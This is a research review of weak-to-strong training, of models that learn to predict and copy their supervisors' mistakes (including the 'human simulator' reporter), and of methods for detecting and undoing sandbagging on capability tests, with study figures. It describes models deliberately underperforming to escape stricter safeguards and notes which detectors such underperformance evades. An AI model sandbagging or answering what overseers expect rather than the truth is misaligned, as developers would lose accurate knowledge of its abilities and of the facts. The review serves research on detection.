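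Many candidates could be useless to anyone else. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes how the researchers tested each one on a weaker network:

1. They took a version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept.
2. They trained this student to match the final version's choices in some of those positions.
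3. They tested it on other positions with the same concept, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

If the student learned a general idea, it should improve on the new positions, and by more than it would from random examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. The figure also depends on finding an earlier version that didn't already know the concept, so a removed concept isn't necessarily one the student tried and failed to learn. A second filter, which kept only concepts that human games don't contain, removed 27.1% of the rest.

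Four chess grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. There was no comparison group, each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, and the later puzzles may have been easier. So it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts, or whether the concepts a weaker network can learn are also the easiest for people. The researchers identified learnable concepts by teaching them to the weaker network, and AlphaZero did not predict what anyone could learn.

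### Forecasts compared with trials

The most reliable way to compare teachers is to train the student on each one's material. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* did this three times for each of 55 teacher-student pairs, for a total of 165 training runs. It then used the results to test methods that need less compute.

One of these comes from Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*. Their score, GRACE, uses the student's gradients, the changes that training on a text would make to the student's weights. It favours teachers whose texts call for small, consistent changes. The newer study proposes the rank-surprisal ratio, which needs only the student's predictions. For each token of a solution, it takes the token's rank among the student's guesses (up to a limit of 100) and its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability:

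rank-surprisal ratio = sum of ranks / sum of surprisals

A lower ratio is better. If a token is the student's first guess, at 60%, its ratio is 1/0.51 = 2.0, and the student learns little from it. A token ranked sixtieth, at 0.1%, has a ratio of 60/6.9 = 8.7 and is probably too unfamiliar to learn from. A second guess at 10% has a ratio of 2/2.3 = 0.9. The best material by this measure is unexpected but still close to what the student might have written.

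| Way of ranking the 11 teachers | Uses the student | Average rank correlation with students' final scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's size | no | 0.01 |
| Teacher's own score | no | 0.23 |
| A language model's rating of the solutions | no | 0.52 |
| A quality score based on word frequencies | no | 0.65 |
| Average surprisal | yes | 0.49 |
| GRACE | yes | 0.59 |
| Rank-surprisal ratio | yes | 0.86 |

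The rank-surprisal ratio did just as well with 200 solutions per teacher as with 5,000, and computing it only requires running the student on them, not training it. But the 0.86 correlation is probably optimistic. It falls to 0.70 when ranks are capped at 50 instead of 100. GRACE also reached 0.86 in the study that introduced it, which used other students and teachers, but only 0.59 here.

Average surprisal is a poor way to choose training text because a student has little left to learn from the text most familiar to it. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) may have this weakness, because its student picks whichever of the teacher's candidate continuations it finds least surprising.

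Of the methods compared, the language model's ratings are the closest to a strong model's forecast. When the researchers used them to pick one of 33 solutions to each problem, the five students averaged 48.5 after training, compared with 44.0 for random picks and 51.3 for the rank-surprisal ratio. The ratings therefore achieved more than half of the ratio's improvement over random picks, and the ratio uses information from the student. The ratings were much worse for picking one teacher from six. The top-rated teacher was Qwen3-235B-Thinking, whose students averaged 43.7, below the average of 45.3 for all six teachers.

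These ratings measured the solutions' general quality and were made without information about the student. A strong model that knew which model the student was and had read some of its answers might do better. But knowing the individual student may matter less than it seems. Choosing by rank-surprisal ratio gave the same teacher, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, for all five students, and that teacher was the best of the six for three of them. As with the difficulty of questions, much of what a forecaster needs to know applies to weak models in general.

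A short trial is a compromise between a forecast and a full training run. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combines features of the training data with measurements from a brief standard run. Across more than 1,300 training runs of one 7B model, this method predicted the final results better than extrapolating from the early part of the run. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol forecast the results of several pretraining runs from the first fifth of each. Its forecasts were good enough to pick a run that finished close to the best.

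These methods can only choose among existing lessons. If none of the 11 teachers suits a student, measuring them more accurately won't help much. Strong models may therefore be more useful for writing candidate lessons than for predicting which will work, as long as they can test a small sample on the student before a full training run.

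## When a strong model learns to predict its supervisor's mistakes

A weak model can also teach a strong one by labelling the examples the strong one trains on. Predicting the weak model well can then be harmful, because a strong model that predicts the labels perfectly reproduces every mistake in them. Developers may have to train models this way when AI systems do work that people can't reliably check.

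Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem at OpenAI with a small model in the role of the human:

1. They fine-tuned the small model, the "supervisor", on correct labels and had it label new examples.
2. They fine-tuned a strong "student" on the supervisor's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the strong model on correct labels. Its score is the "ceiling", the best they could expect from the student.

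Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student outscores its supervisor. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student - supervisor) / (ceiling - supervisor)

The share of the gap recovered is 1 for a student that reaches the ceiling and 0 for a perfect copy of the supervisor. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The supervisors averaged 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, so the share recovered was (82.5 - 79.2)/(86.3 - 79.2) = 0.46.

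This measure can overstate how much a student gained from training if the student was already far better than its supervisor. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained OLMo2-13B on answers from a supervisor that scored 43.1% on multiple-choice questions. The student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after it, and 81.2% when trained on correct answers instead. The gap recovered is 0.83, but the supervisor's answers produced only 12% of the improvement that correct answers did.

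### Copying the supervisor's errors

Burns and colleagues used old models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Students did worse on chess puzzles, where those with the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing. They also did worse at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, usually recovering about 10%.

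The language tasks all had two possible answers, so a student that disagreed with a wrong supervisor had to be right. In a hypothetical task, the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student keeps all of the supervisor's correct answers.

| Supervisor's errors that the student copies | Student's accuracy | Agreement with the supervisor | Gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
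| 100% | 70% | 100% | 0 |
| 80% | 76% | 94% | 0.3 |
| 60% | 82% | 88% | 0.6 |
| 40% | 88% | 82% | 0.9 |

If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that agrees with it more than 70% of the time is copying at least some of its errors. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

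Larger student models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, even though they have more capacity to fit any pattern. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

Some of this agreement may not be copying, because two models can independently get the same question wrong. Goel and colleagues provide a better test by looking only at questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model, which is the same model as the student but trained on correct labels, got right. Students answered 71.9% of these correctly and gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28%. Chance differences between training runs probably explain part of that 28%.

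To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a "confidence loss", which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the label disagrees. EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the experiment with open models. It explains that the simplest version of this loss rounds the student's current answer to yes (100%) or no (0%), then averages it with the supervisor's label. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a 70% chance and the student leans towards "no". With equal weights, the new target for "yes" is (70% + 0%)/2 = 35%, so training now pushes the student towards "no".

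For the largest student and smallest supervisor, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It worked mainly by making the student copy fewer of the supervisor's errors. In a few settings, the student agreed with the supervisor less often than it was correct, which on a two-answer task means it copied fewer than half of those errors. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss. EleutherAI's 8-billion-parameter student beat its supervisor on all 21 tasks that left room for improvement, but the confidence loss helped on only 16 of them, which could be chance.

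### Errors that are easy to predict

Equally accurate supervisors can have very different effects on a student, depending on whether their errors follow a pattern the student can learn. When Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random, students became much more accurate than the labels they were trained on, because random errors can't be predicted. When the supervisor was a simple classifier that used some of the student's own features, the student could reproduce its labels almost exactly and hardly improved on them.

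A follow-up experiment made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average performance gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case because copying a word from the prompt is much easier than predicting a label, but it suggests that students had done well in the original experiment partly because they were bad at predicting their supervisors.

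Real supervisors' errors often follow patterns. A model that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may label a cow on sand as a camel. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses this problem mathematically for a simplified task. With enough weak labels, the student always beats its supervisor if unusual cases are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels. If the shares of unusual cases differ, the student may fail to improve on its supervisor even with unlimited labels.

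A student also gains little from its supervisor's labels if it would have made the same errors anyway. Goel and colleagues found smaller gains on tasks where the untrained student and the supervisor made similar errors. The correlation between error similarity and gain was -0.85, or -0.35 after adjusting for the difference in their accuracy. Across 130 models, they also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A future supervisor and student may therefore share more errors, which training on the supervisor's labels can't correct.

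### The disagreement theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with the supervisor's labels:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error - disagreement

All three quantities are average squared differences. The two errors compare each model's predictions with the truth, and the disagreement compares the student's predictions with the supervisor's labels.

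In this small example, the student can only learn straight lines, and the truth is a straight line.

| Input | Truth | Supervisor's label | Student's best line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 32 | 31 |

The supervisor's error is (4 + 1 + 4)/3 = 3. The student's line differs from the labels by 1, 2 and 1, so the disagreement is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2. The student's own error is 1, exactly the supervisor's error minus the disagreement. The student doesn't reproduce the bend in the labels because no straight line can follow it. But the labels are also too high by 1 on average, and a straight line can reproduce that error exactly. A more flexible student could pass through 12, 19 and 32, but then its error would be the same as the supervisor's.

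The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Straight lines have this property.
- One of those functions matches the truth.
- The student finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's labels.

In the proof, the student is the point in the set closest to the supervisor, and the truth is also in the set. The lines from the student to the truth and to the supervisor therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a student that has limited data and can only approximate the truth. This version adds error terms that shrink as the student gets more data and can approximate the truth more closely.

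Training only the last layer of a network can satisfy the convexity assumption, but training the whole network generally doesn't. The assumption about the truth matters even more. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two situations with identical supervisor labels and identical student predictions, so the disagreement between student and supervisor is 1 in both. In one situation the student's error is 3 lower than the supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher, because the student can't represent part of the truth. Disagreement alone therefore can't prove that a student has improved. Li and Cai show that determining whether it has requires some correct labels or further assumptions about how the supervisors learned.

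### The human simulator

Imitation can be a problem even when all the training labels are correct. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a security camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake that looks real on camera. The predictor must have some information about the swap to forecast the video correctly. The developers therefore train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using only cases where people can be confident of the answer.

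Two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- A **direct translator** takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it in human terms.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

People judge all the training cases correctly, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. Their answers differ only when a plan fools people, which is when the developers need the truth.

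Predictable labelling errors would make training favour a human simulator over a direct translator. If ten of 1,000 training cases fool the people who label them, a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels and a direct translator matches 990. If the ten mistakes were random slips, the simulator couldn't predict them either and would have no advantage.

Simple fixes may not work. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator needs only what a person can see. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how the simulator could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the video.

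A good training score can't rule out a human simulator, but this doesn't mean training will produce one. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a method fails, and they leave open which kind of reporter training would produce. That probably depends on which is easier to learn. The larger students in Burns's experiments copied fewer errors, so the task seems to have been easier for them to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. But when the prompt included the supervisor's answer, copying became easier and the gains almost disappeared.

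Burns and colleagues warn that their main results may be too optimistic for this reason. Their student models were not pretrained to imitate small models, but language models are pretrained on huge amounts of human writing, which should make human supervisors easier to simulate.

None of these experiments tests the version of the argument in which all the training labels are correct and the reporters differ only on new kinds of cases. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, did test students on data unlike their training data, and the students often did worse than their supervisors. A student that simulated its supervisor perfectly would have done exactly as well as the supervisor, so simulation can't fully explain the students' worse performance.

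### Does being bad at prediction protect a model?

Models predicted human learners poorly in the rating and role-play experiments, and when playing a student, they often used knowledge the student wouldn't have. That ruins a role-play, but developers want a strong model trained by a weaker supervisor to use knowledge the supervisor lacks. If the strong model can't predict its supervisor's mistakes, it may have to rely on its own knowledge.

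This is weak protection, because most of those models received only instructions, while weak-to-strong training rewards the student for predicting the supervisor on every example. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) found that fine-tuned models imitate students more realistically than models that are only prompted. Training on human games likewise made the chess program Maia much better than weakened engines at predicting people's moves.

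A human simulator also has an easier task than a model playing a child, because it only has to predict the person's answer, not sound like them or reproduce their reasoning over a long conversation.

Limited training probably does more to keep a strong model from copying its supervisor's mistakes than a lack of skill at predicting them. In Burns et al.'s experiments, student models often improved before they began to fit the supervisor's errors, so using few labels or stopping training early can help. However, a model that already predicts people well may need very few labels to start copying their mistakes. To measure this, researchers could compare students that are equally good at a task but differ in how well they predict the supervisor.

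### Using predicted mistakes to correct the labels

Predicting a supervisor's mistakes can also help if developers use the predictions to correct or discard labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network, which they call a trust function, to estimate from the weak model's activations whether its answer is correct. They then train the student only on the answers with the highest estimates. This raised OLMo2-13B's score from 74.7% to 80.9%, almost as high as with correct labels (81.2%). Of eight students tested on the same benchmarks, five had scores statistically indistinguishable from those they got with correct labels, and one did better.

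The trust function needs correct labels from a similar task. It worked on new sets of multiple-choice questions but became less reliable when the format changed, such as to chess puzzles. People could provide correct labels for easier problems, but these experiments don't show whether a trust function trained on those labels would still work on problems that no person can check.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained strong agents on both the successes and failures of weak ones. The strong agents sometimes outperformed the same model trained on expert examples. But the environment scored every attempt, so the strong agents learned which attempts failed without relying on the weak agents' judgement.

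In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better training methods. On a dataset of chat preferences, two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. They could submit their predictions for scoring without limit, which probably inflated the result. Developers would not have such scores for tasks that nobody can check.

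One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.78, estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong and adjusts its labels to match. Suppose the strong model gives reply B a 70% chance of being better than reply A, but the supervisor prefers A. In cases like this, the supervisor chooses A 80% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better. By Bayes's rule, the chance that B is better is (0.7 × 0.6)/(0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 64%. The student therefore trains on a label that favours B rather than on the supervisor's choice of A.

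When Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. They think the strong model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, and that a better way of eliciting those preferences might help.

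## Detecting a model that pretends to be weaker

A strong model that can predict a weaker one's mistakes could also make those mistakes on purpose. Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and a high score leads to stricter safeguards. A model could avoid those safeguards by deliberately scoring low, which researchers call sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure, where the model lacks the ability, and from refusing a request for safety reasons. In the experiments below, researchers instructed or trained models to sandbag, so they could also measure the models' real ability. A model that sandbags because of goals it picked up in training may behave differently.

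To pass as a weaker model, a model has to do more than score low. It has to fail the questions the weaker model would fail and get the others right. Weakened chess engines lost more games without making beginners' mistakes, and models playing a child who can't borrow in subtraction kept revealing that they could borrow. If a sandbagging model is just as bad at choosing its failures, evaluators could detect it by looking at which questions it fails.

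### How psychologists detect feigned impairment

People sometimes fake memory loss or brain damage to get compensation. One test for this offers two answers to each question, so a person who can't remember will get about half right by guessing. On 100 questions, a guesser scores 35 or lower less than once in 500 attempts. Someone who scores that low almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them.

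*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that forced-choice tests caught 40% to 60% of fakers in laboratory studies and cleared about 95% of honest people. About 40% of fakers choose wrong answers on purpose. Another 45% to 50% guess how the test works and mix right and wrong answers, which keeps their scores close to what random guessing would produce.

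Orthey and colleagues looked for other signs of faking in 73 students who used this mixing strategy while pretending to be red-green colour-blind. In each of 100 trials, a student saw a red and a green square and had to pick the green one. In the standard version of the test, the students' total scores looked like guessing, but they switched between right and wrong answers too often (AUROC 0.69). For 36 of the students, the researchers also varied how faint the colours were. Faintness makes no difference to someone who can't tell red from green, yet it was clearly related to whether 10 of the 36 answered correctly, in one direction for six of them and in the other for four. These students knew which condition to imitate but wrongly predicted how it would affect their answers.

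Orthey and colleagues also describe a patient whom psychologists suspected of faking. He had to remember a five-digit number for 5, 10 or 15 seconds and then pick it out from two options. A five-year-old scored above chance at all three delays. The patient scored at chance after 5 seconds and below chance after the longer delays. He seems to have thought that a few more seconds would make the task much harder for someone with a damaged memory.

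Other tests look for failures on easy questions. In 1986, Gudjonsson and Shackleton proposed a formula for Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test with five sets of 12 visual puzzles that get harder from set A to set E:

decay = (2A + B) - (D + 2E)

Each letter is the number of puzzles solved in that set. Two hypothetical people with the same total can have very different decay scores:

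| | A | B | C | D | E | Total | Decay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuinely weak | 12 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 36 | 27 |
| Faking | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 36 | 7 |

Gudjonsson and Shackleton told some people to do substantially worse than they could, and these people did about equally badly on each of the first four sets. The formula separated them very well from people who answered honestly. But a cut-off usually works best on the data used to choose it, and a 1999 replication misclassified 31% of people.

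The formula works worst against people who fake carefully. In *Detection of Malingering Through the Use of Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices*, Andrade, Tharakan and Chari (2001) asked 47 volunteers to look impaired without getting caught, then had them take the test honestly the next day. The volunteers averaged 35.7 out of 60 when faking and 48.6 when answering honestly, but their results fell from set to set in much the same way both times. The formula passed 59.6% of the faked tests as genuine and flagged 10.6% of the honest ones. It seems to produce fewer false alarms among real patients. When Evans, Needham and Wilson (2000) applied it to 81 people with brain injuries in *Performance of individuals with brain injury on the Ravens Matrices*, it flagged 2.5% of them.

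Newer tests face the same trade-off between missing fakers and flagging honest people. *Performance validity in outpatients with multiple sclerosis and cognitive complaints* describes a memory test that catches 84% of fakers at a cut-off that clears 90% of honest people. At a cut-off that clears 95%, it catches only 67%. *The Multi-Level Pattern Memory Test (MPMT)* (Omer and Braw, 2021) introduces a test that compares a person's performance across several stages. It distinguished fakers from honest people, but somewhat less well than an established test.

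### Person-fit on two answer patterns

The decay formula works for only one test, but person-fit statistics serve a similar purpose for any test whose item difficulties are known. In this example, two models each answer three of six questions correctly, and the Rasch formula estimates an ability of 0 for both.

| Item difficulty | -2.5 | -1.5 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Chance of the whole pattern |
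| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success at ability 0 | 92% | 82% | 62% | 38% | 18% | 8% | |
| Model A | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 22% |
| Model B | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | 0.05% |

The last column shows the product of the chances of the six results. Model A's pattern is about 400 times as likely as Model B's, because Model B failed the easiest question and solved the hardest.

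A common person-fit statistic, l_z, takes the logarithm of the pattern's probability, subtracts the average value for a test-taker of that ability, and divides by the standard deviation. Very low values are suspicious. Model A gets 1.0 and Model B gets -3.6.

A strong model that failed half the questions at random would often produce patterns like Model B's. It would get the easiest question wrong 50% of the time, compared with 8% for a model whose true ability is 0. But cheating and careless answering can also lower l_z, so a low value doesn't show that a model is sandbagging.

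A similar check detects some faking in people. In *Using Overt and Covert Items in Self-Report Personality Tests*, Rasch fit statistics flagged unexpected answers more often when people were told to fake a personality trait than when they answered sincerely.

Person-fit checks only whether a model's answers are plausible for some model of its apparent ability, so a sandbagging model doesn't have to predict the failures of any particular weaker model. A general sense of which questions are hard would help it avoid the most implausible patterns. The earlier experiments suggest that strong models have this sense, although it is weakest on the questions that only some models can answer.

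### Person-fit on safety tests

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated item difficulties for eight safety benchmarks from the answers of 192 language models. They tested person-fit on 196 questions from HarmBench, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests. They used a version of IRT that also estimates how sharply each item separates stronger from weaker test-takers.

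To make models sandbag, the researchers told them that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every question (uniform), only to the kind of harm that the model handled worst (targeted), or only when a certain phrase appeared (triggered). It was either worded plainly, gave the model a persona, or offered an incentive. The researchers set the cut-off so that person-fit would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. The table shows how many sandbagging runs person-fit caught.

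| Wording | Targeted | Triggered | Uniform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Persona | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Incentive | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All | 90% | 97% | 35% |

Person-fit detected at least 80% of the selective sandbagging with every wording but missed most of the uniform sandbagging. A model that becomes stricter on every question looks much like one that was always strict, so its answers are still consistent with each other. Selective sandbagging is easier to detect because it makes a model strict on some questions and lenient on others that are just as hard.

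Comparing a model with its own past results works better for uniform sandbagging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's ability from 40 questions and looked for a large change. This caught 84% of the uniform runs, and the two methods together caught 94% to 97% of each kind. The comparison requires an earlier result from when the model answered honestly, so it can't catch a model that has sandbagged from the start.

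A false-alarm rate of 10% is also a problem if sandbagging is rare. Suppose five of 100 models sandbag selectively. Person-fit would catch four or five of them and flag nine or ten of the 95 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged models would be honest. A low l_z is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, not proof that it is sandbagging.

The experiment's main limitation is that it tested refusals, not feigned incapacity. HarmBench counts a refusal as the right answer, so the instruction to be cautious raised the models' scores without requiring any knowledge of what a weaker model can do. To hide its knowledge of chemistry, a model would have to choose which chemistry questions to get wrong, and it might do this better or worse than it followed an instruction to refuse. The exact rates are also uncertain because each cell of the table has only about ten runs.

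### Missing a target score

A model pretending to be weaker has to know which questions it can solve itself, even if it already knows which ones a weaker model would fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. All of the models overestimated their success rate, although most could tell which tasks they were more likely to solve. More capable models were not generally better at this, but overconfidence fell steadily across the Claude models.

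Experience of failure only partly reduced the models' overconfidence. In a second experiment, models could accept or decline each of nine tasks in a row, gaining $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Some models, especially the Claude Sonnet ones, learned to decline more tasks, but every model still expected to solve more than half. On longer software tasks, the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The experiments on short tasks turned off the models' reasoning so that they couldn't solve a task before making an estimate.

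Barkan and colleagues infer that an overconfident model aiming for a particular score would undershoot it. Suppose a model predicts that it will solve 90% of the questions it tries but actually solves 70%, and it is aiming for 50 out of 100. It tries 56, because 90% of 56 is about 50, and deliberately fails the other 44. It solves only about 39 of the 56, so it scores 39. If it had predicted its success rate correctly, it would have tried 71.

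The companion essay *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) applies this calculation to the models' own estimates. It considers a model that has seen the whole test and deliberately fails the questions it is least sure of, and a model that has to decide on each question separately. If the models had aimed for GPT-4.1's score in order to look moderately capable, every one would have looked suspiciously weak, scoring well below Llama Scout, the weakest model in the comparison.

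No model sandbagged in these calculations. The effect disappears if a model can solve every question, because it is then right to expect success. According to the essay, models with a true score of 100% hit lower targets fairly accurately in earlier experiments by van der Weij and colleagues. To detect undershooting, evaluators therefore need to include questions that are too hard for the model. They also need some idea of what the model should score, since a score of 39 looks normal for a weak model.

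In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) told models to perform at a given percentage of their ability on four-option multiple-choice questions. The table shows the share of questions each model got right.

| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full ability | 97% | 98% | 90% |
| 80% | 98% | 97% | about 90% |
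| 60% | 98% | 92% | about 90% |
| 40% | 22% | 13% | 90% |
| 20% (Claude) or 30% (Gemini) | 1% | 1% | |

Claude and Gemini barely changed their answers when asked to score 80%, and when asked to score 40% they did worse than guessing. They may have had trouble turning a percentage into a decision about each question. A model that answers questions one at a time can reach 60% only by failing some of them at random. If it treats "60%" as an instruction to do fairly well, it will get nearly everything right, and if it treats "20%" as an instruction to do badly, it will get nearly everything wrong. Overconfidence can't explain the results, because both models could solve almost every question.

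The psychologists' test would flag the lowest scores. Guessing gets about 25% of these questions right, so a model that scores 1% must be using its knowledge of the right answers to avoid them. Such a low score shows that the model has the ability, but not why the model is hiding it.

The wording of the instruction also matters. When Gan and colleagues told one frontier model to answer as a beginner, it scored 32% and its errors looked more natural. But in the experiments described earlier, GPT-4.1 did slightly better than usual when it played a weak student. Neither approach gives a model reliable control over its score.

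Overconfidence may not remain a useful sign of sandbagging, since developers have good reasons to reduce it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to solve a question or pass it to a stronger system. They scored the decisions with macro F1, which gives equal weight to both choices and has a maximum of 1. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.51 to 0.80 on mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 on science, without making it worse at solving the problems. Being able to judge which questions it can solve would also help a model trying to hit a target score.

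### Favourite answer positions

Small models seem to sandbag more crudely. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to underperform, as if they were much weaker. The questions came from four subjects in MMLU-Pro and had ten options each, so guessing gives 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below that, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

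Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction to perform like a weaker model. But both could avoid right answers, scoring only 2% to 3% in economics when Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be correct. That task is clear, whereas performing like a weaker model leaves open which questions to fail and how.

The third model, Llama-3-8B, complied by favouring certain answer positions. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), it answered 2,000 questions with the options in their original order and again with them moved to new positions. Its score fell from 38% when it answered honestly to 22% when it sandbagged. While sandbagging, it chose option E 51% of the time in the original order and 50% of the time after the options moved. After the move, it got 72%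 of questions right when the correct answer was E, nearly twice its honest score, but only 4% when the correct answer was A.

An evaluator could easily run this check by moving the options around and counting how often the model picks each letter, without access to its internal activity. But the clustering of answers by position is clear only over many questions. Llama picked the same letter before and after the move on only 37% of questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for confirming that it was following position. The clustering also appeared in only one of the three models, and other unusual instructions might cause it in a model that isn't sandbagging. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far below chance in Gan and colleagues' experiment, so larger models may be more likely to avoid the right answers than to favour a position.

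Gan and colleagues found both position clustering and badly chosen failures in a model trained to be weaker. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the answers of Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model from the same family, until the two were about equally accurate on multiple-choice questions.

| | Smaller model | Larger model trained to be weaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the hardest third solved | 15% | 41% |
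| Correlation between difficulty and success | -0.60 | -0.35 |
| Share of answers on the most common letter | 27% | 46% |

The larger model solved too many hard questions and failed too many easy ones for a model of its apparent ability. If it had failed questions at random, the correlation would have been -0.27, so it had learned only a little in training about which questions to fail. When the researchers lowered its accuracy further, up to 97% of its answers were the same letter. Two Llama models trained in the same way also came to favor a single letter, but a different one.

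This is the most direct evidence that a poor choice of failures can expose a model that pretends to be weaker. It is limited, though, because the difficulty ratings came from only six models of at most 9 billion parameters, each run with two settings. The signs were also missing when the task was to write commands for software tools, which have no answer letters to favour, and the larger model's errors closely matched the smaller one's. Even on the multiple-choice questions, two people who sorted the models' written answers by type of error found the same kinds in about the same proportions, so someone who read the answers one by one would probably have noticed nothing unusual.

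### Restoring the hidden ability

Evaluators can also try to undo sandbagging rather than detect it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team try to identify the underperforming ones. Detection methods that relied on outputs alone failed against models trained to resemble weaker ones.

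Further training worked better. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But the same training also improved some of the honest models, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Even with this method, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly, up from one without it.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. The higher score after training is the relevant one for judging how dangerous a model could be, even if the model was honest and its score rose because it learned from the demonstration.

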